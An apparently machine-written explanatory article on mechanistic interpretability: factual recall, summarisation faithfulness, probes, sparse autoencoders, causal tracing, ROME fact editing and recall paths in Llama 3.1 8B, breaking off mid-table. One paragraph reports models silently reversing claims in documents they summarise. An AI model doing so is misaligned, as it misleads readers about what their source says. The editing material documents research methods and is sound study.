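# Mechanistic interpretability of factual recall and summarisation in large language models

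## Facts, summaries and the tools for looking inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Much of the work now concerns large language models, networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Anyone with a copy of such a model can inspect every number in it, but the numbers are hard to interpret because no programmer wrote the rules. Training adjusted billions of unlabelled numbers, called weights, until the predictions improved. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 mechanistic interpretability papers and describes the field's aim as reverse engineering, which means taking the network apart into components whose causal roles a person can follow.

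Researchers know far more about how models recall facts than about how they summarise. In factual recall, a model given the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" continues with "German". The answer comes from the model's weights rather than the prompt, and whatever a model can state without a document in the prompt is called parametric knowledge. In summarisation, the user supplies a document and wants a shorter text that keeps to it. Mishra (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, complained that most interpretability work overlooks summarisation.

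### Factuality and faithfulness

A summary is factual if what it says is true of the world, and faithful if the source document supports everything in it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) illustrates the difference with a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London with 70% of the votes cast. One model's summary mentioned "the 2016 London mayoral election". The year is correct but appears nowhere in the article, so the detail is factual but unfaithful. The same summary invented a Conservative MP named Zac Goldwin, a detail that is neither factual nor faithful. If the BBC had misprinted the 70% as 17%, a summary that repeated the error would be faithful but false, while one that corrected it would be true but unfaithful.

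People use the word "hallucination" for both kinds of fault. Maynez and colleagues used it for faithfulness errors, meaning any part of a summary that the document does not support. They separated intrinsic errors, which garble material from the document (one summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor), from extrinsic errors, which add material from outside it. Human raters found faithfulness errors in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic errors were also factually false. Models have improved a great deal since then. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) found a rate of about 6% for GPT-5, though they counted sentences rather than whole summaries.

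Ding and colleagues also needed a class for sentences that follow from the document only with the help of outside knowledge. In their example, Jack Nicklaus wears a green jacket in a golf story and wins the Masters Tournament in the summary. The summary is correct, but readers can check it against the story only if they know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. About 9% of the sentences, averaged over models, fell into this class. Whether they count as faults is partly a matter of convention. Maynez and colleagues would accept an addition that is true, whereas *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs judges to reject any claim that the source does not directly support or trivially entail.

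False documents are harder to summarise faithfully, and better models handle them worse. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short reports and had 22 model versions summarise them. The reports in each pair were identical except that one contained a claim the models accept and the other a claim that conflicts with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim faithfully about 99% of the time when it matched the model's parametric knowledge, and 66.7% of the time when it did not. (A summary with a clearly separate disclaimer still counted as faithful.) Claude tended to refuse openly, whereas one version of the open model Tulu 3 70B reversed the claim without notice in 46.9% of the safety-related documents. Such a reversal misleads readers who want to know what was in the document, although some might welcome the correction.

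### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. From then on there is one vector per token position, and it passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta). Each layer adds something to it. The running total at a position is the residual stream, and for one position and one layer the rule is:

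new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention output depends on the old vectors at this position and all earlier ones. The MLP output depends only on the sum so far (old vector plus attention output) at this position. As Zhang and colleagues explain, addition matters a good deal for interpretability because each layer adds to the stream, so the final vector is a sum of contributions and a researcher can ask which component supplied each one. Real models also rescale the vector along the way, which the usual equations leave out.

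Information moves between positions only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads. A head working at the word "is" computes a score for every position up to its own, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Separate parts of the head determine which positions the information comes from and what the head copies. Attention can therefore carry information about Merkel to the end of the sentence, where the model has to produce its answer.

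The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block) processes each position separately. Its hidden units are called neurons. Each neuron has key weights, which act as a pattern, and value weights, which form a vector. The better the incoming vector fits the pattern, the larger the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its value vector by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Many researchers therefore treat MLPs as a kind of memory in which a pattern retrieves stored content.

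After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a large matrix, the unembedding matrix, and gets one output score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the vocabulary held only "German", "English" and "French", with logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The model appends a token, usually a likely one, and repeats the process for the next.

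### Reading activations: probes and lenses

Activations are the values that a particular input produces inside the network, and the tools that need the least compute read them without changing anything. One such tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. To build one for truth, a researcher runs many true and false statements through the model, saves the residual stream vector at some layer, and fits a flat boundary between the two groups. If the boundary also separates new statements, information about truth is present at that layer in an accessible form, though the model may not use it. A high score does not always show that the information is present, because a probe can score well by memorising individual words, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore also train probes on random labels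 as a control.

A lens translates activations into words. The original, the logit lens, takes the vector from a middle layer and applies the unembedding matrix as if the network ended there. It needs no training or labelled data. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of multilingual models in which the middle layers came out as English concepts even when the task was in another language. The method assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is only roughly true, so an unreadable list of words proves little. A readable list, like a successful probe, does not establish what the later layers do with the information. The Jacobian lens, a newer related method, has been used in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

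### Decomposing activations: neurons and features

A probe finds only the concept a researcher chose to look for, whereas decomposition tries to find the units the model itself uses. Neurons were the obvious candidates but mostly proved to be poor ones, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names.

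The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations, so that concepts share neurons. In a toy version from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. If cat and chair come up at once, all three neurons fire, and bread seems to be there too. Such a code therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time and the network can tolerate some interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, developed the idea in very small networks and predicted that some neurons would respond to one thing and others to several, as they do in real networks. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

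A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ x̂ = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as x has dimensions. Each direction d_j is a feature, and researchers usually name it after the texts on which it is active.

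Individual SAE features may well be real, but a readable label and a good benchmark score are weak evidence that the model itself computes with a given feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four SAE designs each accounted for 71% of the variance, which would normally count as success, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. On real models, the researchers froze parts of the SAE at random values or held them close to random ones. These versions scored about as well as fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features looked, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour.

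### Intervening: patching, ablation and steering

Researchers test whether a component matters by changing it and observing the output. In activation patching, they replace the component's value with one from another run. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, pair "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which yields "German", with "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which yields "English". They choose substitute names with the same number of tokens so that every position in one prompt corresponds to a position in the other.

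Researchers save the activations from the Gates run, then run the Merkel sentence again and, at one layer, replace the vector at the name's position with the Gates vector. The model then recomputes everything after that point. If the output changes to "English", that location held information that distinguishes Merkel from Gates, and the later computation depended on it. The new answer has to be "English" rather than just any wrong word, because random noise could also destroy "German", which would show only that the computation was damaged. If the output stays "German", the answer did not depend on the original vector at that location, but at a late layer this may be because attention heads had already copied the information forward. The reverse experiment, with Merkel's vector in the Gates sentence, tests whether the vector is enough to produce "German". Researchers often track the logit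 of "German" minus the logit of "English" to catch effects too small to change the answer. Causal tracing, familiar from work on GPT-2 XL, is a variant that corrupts the name with noise and then restores the original activations piece by piece.

Ablation removes a component by setting its output to zero or to an average, or by subtracting a direction from the residual stream. If performance drops, the model depended on the component for those inputs. If performance does not drop, the component may be idle, or another component may do the same job in its absence. Hochman and colleagues found such backup routes for most of the facts they tested.

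Steering replaces an activation x with x + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average activation on prompts that bring out some behaviour minus the average on prompts that bring out its opposite. Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the behaviour, but not that the model relies on that direction when it runs normally. A direction that mixes several concepts will also have side effects.

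*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes researchers as moving from asking whether a model encodes a property, to whether a component causes a behaviour, to what algorithm connects input and output. Researchers answer the last question with a circuit, a set of components and connections that they propose as the cause of the behaviour. Attribution graphs, which have been used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, show such connections between features.

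### Correlation against causation

Reading a piece of information from a model and intervening on it can give opposite results about whether it matters. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the latest one still open. A probe could recover the depth of nesting from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing the depth direction there did not reduce accuracy. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket back to its partner, cut accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a link chosen at random. The models may still use depth, since further tests suggested that it helps the attention head find the partner. The models were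 also tiny and the task was artificial.

In a real language model the split looks milder. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly and broke down a truth probe for the model into SAE features. Removing features that weighed heavily in the probe and also strongly influenced the model's output flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On statements not used to select the features, the contrast shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the ordering is better supported than the size of the difference.

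Activations can also affect a model's output when a probe fails to decode the relevant information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, middle-layer activations affected the predicted count even though a probe could barely decode the count from them.

### Why one word is easier to study than a summary

The Merkel experiment works because the answer is one word. There is one position to watch, with a right token and a wrong token to compare. Hochman and colleagues kept only prompts whose answer is a single token that the model gets right. For a summary, Mishra writes the probability of the text y given the document x as a product over its m tokens:

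p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_m | x, y_1, …, y_{m−1})

In the news collection that Mishra used, articles average 766 words and summaries 53. If a model gives each token of a 53-token summary a probability of 0.9, the whole summary has a probability of only about 0.4%, even though there may be nothing wrong with it. The rest of the probability belongs to other wordings, many of them just as good. Under the guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a faithful sentence can paraphrase, omit details, use broader or more specific terms, and combine information from different parts of the text. So when a patch changes the wording of a summary, that alone doesn't show whether the content has changed, and a person or another model has to judge. Once a single word differs, every later prediction also starts from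 a different text, which spoils the position-by-position comparison that patching depends on.

It is also hard to say which part of an article plays the role that a subject's name, such as Bill Gates, plays in a factual recall prompt. A researcher can swap one name in an article and check whether the name in the summary changes with it, but that mostly tests copying. A summariser also has to select a few facts out of hundreds of words, compress them, and rewrite them in sentences that the article may not contain. Rewriting can make a summary less faithful. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) found in *FEQA* that the summaries of that time were more likely to be unfaithful the fewer words they shared with the source. Selection may be the hardest of these steps to study by patching, because a fact that the summary leaves out has no output token whose logit a researcher could follow.

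## Locating and editing single facts in GPT-2 XL

Much of the research on factual recall goes back to experiments on GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is weak by current standards. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where the model stores a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle, and then rewrote the fact by changing one matrix of weights. The edits worked, at least for one fact at a time, but their explanation of why has held up less well.

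### MLPs as key-value memories

The idea that MLPs store facts already had some support. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They picked 160 neurons at random, collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows.

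The evidence about values was weaker. Geva and colleagues used the unembedding matrix to turn each neuron's value vector into a prediction, then compared its top word with the word following the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. The two words almost never matched in the lower ten layers. In the upper layers they matched about 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. Hundreds of neurons were also active at once in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. A fact is therefore unlikely to be stored in a single neuron. Meng and colleagues instead treated a whole weight matrix as the memory.

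### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should yield "Seattle". They ran each prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run they left the model alone and saved all its activations. The correct word had an average probability of 27%.
2. In the corrupted run they added random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The probability fell to about 8.5%.
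3. In the restoration run they added the same noise but put back the clean vector at one token position and one layer, then let the model compute the rest.

The gain from the second run to the third is the indirect effect of the restored vector:

indirect effect = p(answer, corrupted with one vector restored) − p(answer, corrupted)

The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there. The middle-layer result is more interesting because the model can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. At the last token of "Space Needle", it seems to retrieve information about the Space Needle before it has processed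 "is in downtown", the words that indicate which fact is needed.

Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. They restored ten neighbouring layers together, because restoring one layer's MLP or attention output generally had almost no effect, so their results localise facts to a band of layers rather than a single layer. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

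To separate the vector's effect from that of the MLPs that process it, the researchers then restored a clean vector at the subject token but froze that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention instead did not produce this difference. So the answer depended on computation in the middle-layer MLPs.

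From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add its stored properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. This pattern is an average from which individual facts depart. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was not "Electric". The average pattern has replicated well, however. Meng and colleagues found it in models of up to 20 billion weights, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the tracing results on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

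### Rewriting a fact with ROME

If a fact is an entry in a memory, it should be possible to overwrite the entry. Meng and colleagues built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), to test this. ROME changes the matrix W that holds the value weights of all the neurons in one MLP. It treats the vector of neuron activations as a key k and the MLP's output as a value v, so that looking something up means computing v = Wk. (Geva and colleagues had used "key" for the incoming weights of one neuron.)

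Suppose W already stores many pairs, with the old keys as the columns of a matrix K and the old values as the columns of V. Suppose also that training has made W the best fit, in the sense that it minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

An editor wants a new matrix Ŵ that fits the old pairs as well as possible but maps a chosen key k* exactly to a chosen value v*. This is least squares with a constraint. A vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ enforces the constraint, and the condition becomes

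ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V. With C = KKᵀ, which is symmetric, this leaves

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Substituting this into Ŵk* = v* gives Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*), and therefore

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The factor v* − Wk* is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the memory currently returns. The update is rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector. Nobody has a list of the old keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 activation vectors recorded on Wikipedia text.

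To edit a real fact, they ran the model on short texts ending in the subject and averaged the neuron activations at the subject's last token to get k*. They then used gradient descent to find v*, an MLP output that would make the model produce the new answer. A penalty discouraged changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the edit would change the city but the model would still describe the Space Needle as a tower. They made the edit at layer 18, near the centre of the band of layers they had identified by tracing.

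### Why an edit has side effects

As a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so the memory returns every key unchanged, and let the edit map k* = (1, 1) to v* = (3, 1). Before the edit, the memory returns (1, 1) for k*, so the difference from v* is (2, 0). The denominator is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, and the update is the column (2, 0) times the row (1, 1), divided by 2. The new matrix has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1).

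The edited key gives (3, 1), as intended. The key (1, −1) still gives (1, −1), because it is at right angles to k*. But the key (1, 0), which nobody meant to touch, now gives (2, 0) instead of (1, 0). In general the edit shifts the value of any key k by

(v* − Wk*) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The edit therefore also changes the outputs for subjects whose keys overlap with the edited one, in proportion to the overlap. The matrix C limits the damage by steering the change away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily. If C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal, meaning that old keys use the first direction more, the edit would change the output for (1, 0) by only 0.4 instead of 1, but it would change the output for (0, 1) by 1.6. An edit can leave a key's output unchanged only if that key has no overlap with the edited one, and superposition makes overlap common.

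### Results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues assembled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, to test ROME. Each record specifies a change, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to another city. It also contains paraphrases of the prompt, which should produce the new answer, and prompts about neighbouring subjects such as the Louvre, which should still produce "Paris". An edit succeeds on a prompt if the intended answer is more probable than the other one. The table gives the success rates for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records. MEND is a separate network trained to predict weight changes.

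| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. Its edits could also affect related facts in sensible ways. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model placed it near Loch Lomond. After another edit, which made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model oddly described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Human raters found text generated after ROME edits more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less fluent, than text generated after limited fine-tuning.

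When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every combination of layer and token, edits worked best in the middle layers at the last subject token. Tracing had identified the same region, and they took the agreement as evidence that the facts were stored there.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

That agreement was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether it holds for individual facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing a given layer should work better for the facts that tracing places in that layer. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion weights, recalls correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the lost probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs around a layer, and how far a ROME edit at that layer moved the probability of the new answer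 towards 100%.

The correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Edits succeeded even though many of the facts traced to layers that ROME and its successors never edit.

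A ceiling effect could account for some of this, since ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation among facts for tracing to explain. But the finding also holds for scores with more room to vary. For paraphrases, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added 2.4 points. Hase and colleagues also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model give the right answer when noise was added to the subject. Across five tasks and four editing methods, tracing never added more than 3.2 points. It did no better on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, and the results for GPT-2 XL were similar.

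Hase and colleagues explain this by noting that the residual stream is a sum, so an edit at one layer can outweigh the other layers' contributions even if the fact was stored elsewhere. The redundant recall paths that later researchers found in Llama 3.1 8B are compatible with this explanation. Tracing had correctly identified the last subject token, where ROME works best, so Hase and colleagues did not dismiss it. They concluded that finding where a model carries information is a different problem from finding where best to change it. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored at the edited location, although Meng and colleagues had used it as evidence of that.

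Tracing a single fact may also be too unstable to predict much. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. These are only a few examples, but someone choosing a single layer to edit could hardly rely on such a trace.

Some later results are more favourable to tracing, though they again mostly concern averages. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing effects and editing success were closely correlated across layers in LLaDA (0.98) but much less so in Dream (0.33). *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested a version of Gemma 3 that handles both images and text. Editing layers chosen by tracing scored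 75.0 on a fine-grained test of generalisation, against 70.9 for editing the last three layers, but did worse on the matching test for side effects (17.4 against 19.8). Tracing is thus a reasonable way to pick a rough range of layers for a new model, and *Moir* (2026) still uses it for that, but it gives almost no guidance for editing a particular fact.

### The old fact survives

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that ROME overrides a fact without erasing it. They looked for a set of weights that every edit depends on. Using thousands of separate ROME edits, they trained a single mask, a fixed list of positions in the edited matrix to set to zero, to make the original answers more probable than the new ones again. They then tested the mask on edits of other facts. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the matrix restored the original answer's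 lead over the new one for 82% of these unseen edits. The figure was 79% for a Llama model and 68% for a Qwen model. A mask trained on other subjects can hardly have supplied the original facts, so they must have survived somewhere in the model.

Holmov and colleagues also compared what MLPs and attention contributed to the answer before and after an edit. In GPT-2 XL, the edit increased the edited layer's contribution to 35 times its normal size. Attention in later layers picked up this signal, while the later MLPs behaved much as before. The new answer had an average probability of 87% after the edit, compared with 4.5% for the original answer before it. Applying the mask while ROME was making an edit reduced its success rate from 98% to 38%. On this account, ROME works by drowning out the old fact, which is close to what Hase and colleagues had guessed.

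### Effects on related facts

Changing one fact about the world usually changes others. If a footballer moves to a new club, their league may change too, while their nationality stays the same. Researchers use "ripple effects" both for changes that should follow from an edit and for changes that should not happen but do. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes updating related facts and preserving other facts as conflicting goals, since an edit that changes related facts together can easily change facts that should stay the same.

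Editing a fact in a model's weights often fails to update related facts. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits by Roi Cohen and colleagues, on which methods that change weights got fewer than half of the related facts right. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better, because the model could then combine it with other knowledge, like any other statement it reads. A ROME edit does not even carry over to the same fact stated in the opposite direction. As Meng and colleagues noted, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Holmov and colleagues attribute such failures to the old fact surviving the edit and remaining available to every computation that the amplified signal does not reach. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments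 tested whether edits could be reversed and did not measure related facts.

An edit can cause unwanted changes beyond related facts. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes effects on other facts about the same subject from effects on facts that seem unrelated but have similar internal representations. The ROME formula predicts the second kind, since the size of a side effect depends on how much the keys overlap, not on what the facts mean. Tests that check only the edited subject will miss these effects.

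### Repeated edits and general ability

Even a single edit can harm the rest of the model. Holmov and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. One ROME edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and to over a million in extreme cases. The perplexity of the Llama model they tested rose only from 9.46 to 9.59, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

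Repeated edits are harder still, because each one can disturb the last. In the two-dimensional example, if a second edit repairs the side effect by mapping (1, 0) back to (1, 0), the formula gives a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). This repairs the side effect, but the key from the first edit now returns (2, 1) instead of (3, 1). Solving for both edits together gives a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), which satisfies both. The two facts were therefore compatible, and the error came only from making the edits in sequence.

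The same happens in real models. MEMIT, a successor to ROME from the same group, spreads its changes over several layers and can write thousands of facts in one batch. AlphaEdit confines each change to directions that existing knowledge does not use. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, applied both methods to Llama 3 8B one fact at a time. Both had failed by about 2,000 edits, with editing success and the model's ability to classify the sentiment of a sentence dropping sharply. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits. AlphaEdit's protection is imperfect because it estimates the unused directions from a finite sample of keys (*FedAlphaEdit*, 2026). It is still a large improvement on ROME. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) tested long series of edits, in which AlphaEdit averaged between 0.43 and 0.54 on a scale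 from 0 to 1, while R-ROME, a version of ROME modified to prevent collapse, never averaged more than about 0.10.

Liu and colleagues trace the collapse to the growth of the edited weights. They proved upper limits on the size of the weight matrix after t edits. The limit grows in proportion to t if each edit is made without accounting for earlier ones, and with the logarithm of t if the editor protects earlier keys, as AlphaEdit does. The limit stays constant for their method, which keeps a running record of past keys so that each new edit gives the same matrix as redoing the whole batch. This match is exact only when edits to one layer do not alter the keys of the next. In experiments, the methods ranked in the same order by weight growth, and performance fell as the weights grew.

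After 10,000 CounterFact edits with this method, Qwen3 8B still gave the new answer for 91.3% of them. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 72.5% after 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. But the edits remained shallow, carrying over to paraphrases 49% of the time. The score for leaving unrelated prompts unchanged was already just 11.3% after 1,000 edits and fell to 8.8% after 10,000.

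## Tracing how Llama 3.1 8B recalls a fact

The editing experiments show how to override a fact, but not how an unedited model gets from a name to an answer. Two studies from 2026 examine this in Llama 3.1 8B. Hochman and colleagues studied whole layers and found that the model has more than one way to compute most facts, which makes recall look harder to understand than researchers had thought. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied single neurons. They found that a fact is spread over many neurons, but that most of these stand for something recognisably related to it, which instead makes recall look easier to understand than researchers had thought.

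### The three-stage account

Both studies start from an account that Mor Geva and three co-authors set out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), using older models such as GPT-2 XL. For the prompt "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", it runs as follows:

1. Early layers gather the whole name at its last token. MLPs then add attributes the model has stored about Merkel, such as her nationality and profession. Researchers call this step enrichment.
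2. Information about the relation, "mother tongue", moves forward to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads at the last token use that information to pick the relevant attribute out of the enriched vector.

Geva's team worked out the order by preventing the last token from attending to chosen words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the relation words disrupted the model's predictions at lower layers than blocking the name did. Later work, summarised by Hochman and colleagues, found that a roughly linear transformation of the vector at the name's last token is enough to decode the attribute for many relations, though not all. When the relation comes after the name, as it does here, the model can also look up facts at the relation words and at the end of the prompt, using deeper layers.

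Word order also affects how the model could retrieve the fact. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation comes before the name, so the name's tokens can attend to "mother tongue" and the model could in principle retrieve the language directly, without first retrieving general facts about her. Most of the prompts in the Hochman study have this order, so its results are weak evidence on whether enrichment adds general facts about the subject or only those relevant to the question.

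### Additive recall

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda and three colleagues studied how a small model recalls the sport an athlete plays, and tried to explain enrichment one neuron at a time. They narrowed the lookup down to a few early MLP layers but could not satisfactorily explain what the individual neurons did.

Bilal Chughtai, Alan Cooney and Nanda then revised the third stage in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024). They found that several components contribute independently to the right answer, and that one alone is often not enough to produce it. Some attention heads respond mainly to the subject and raise the logits of many of its attributes, including irrelevant ones. Others respond mainly to the relation and raise the logits of every answer of the right type, whatever the subject. The correct answer ends up with the highest logit because both kinds of head raise it.

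Suppose, with invented numbers, that the name adds 2 only to the logits of "German" and "Germany", while the relation adds 2 only to those of "German" and "English". If these three words were the whole vocabulary, either contribution alone would give "German" a probability of 47%, tied with one wrong word, and both together would give it 79%.

The additive account also affects how to interpret patching experiments. The Merkel and Gates prompts are both about a person's mother tongue, so both runs include the push towards languages in general, and swapping the name leaves most of it in place. Such experiments therefore mainly measure how the model selects German from among languages.

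### Locking the name's vectors

Hochman and colleagues wanted to know how much processing the name needs before the model can answer. They used an operation they call lock. It takes the vectors at the name's positions after some layer and copies them into all later layers at the same positions. The name then stops changing, while the word "is" continues through the remaining layers as usual and can still attend to the frozen vectors. If the model still answers "German", the name needed no further processing. The researchers look for the earliest layer at which this works:

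sufficient layer = min { ℓ : answer with the name locked after layer ℓ = normal answer }

For the Merkel prompt, used to illustrate the method, this is layer 9. Across 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, the average was layer 4.61 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and layer 7.97 in Qwen3 8B, an open Alibaba model with 36. Some facts needed processing up to layer 15 or even 20. The averages are consistent with the three-stage account, which also places enrichment in the early to middle layers.

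### Isolating a path

Lock shows where the processing can stop, but not which earlier layers matter. To find those, the researchers used a second operation, isolate, which sends the initial vectors for "Angela Merkel" directly into a later layer and fills the skipped layers with activations from the Bill Gates prompt. Any token that attends to the name in a skipped layer therefore receives information from the Gates activations. If the answer is still "German", the skipped layers were not needed. The vectors can skip layers because all layers share one residual stream.

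The search tries the longest jump first. In the illustration, jumping to layer 5 produces "English", so the jump is too long, but jumping to layer 4 keeps "German". The search then continues from the output of layer 4, and the longest jump that works from there leads to layer 8. At each step, the model must also still give the right answer when the name is locked at layer 9. The search ends when locking the latest output is enough to produce the right answer. The layers it has kept are called an attribute-computation path.

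They then ran the search again without the upper limit of layer 9. Because the search always favours long jumps, it then tends to find a different path through deeper layers, if one exists. It found an alternative for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The table gives averages for the first (primary) path and the alternative. The last two rows come from follow-up tests on the vectors at the end of the path.

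| | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen3, primary | Qwen3, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
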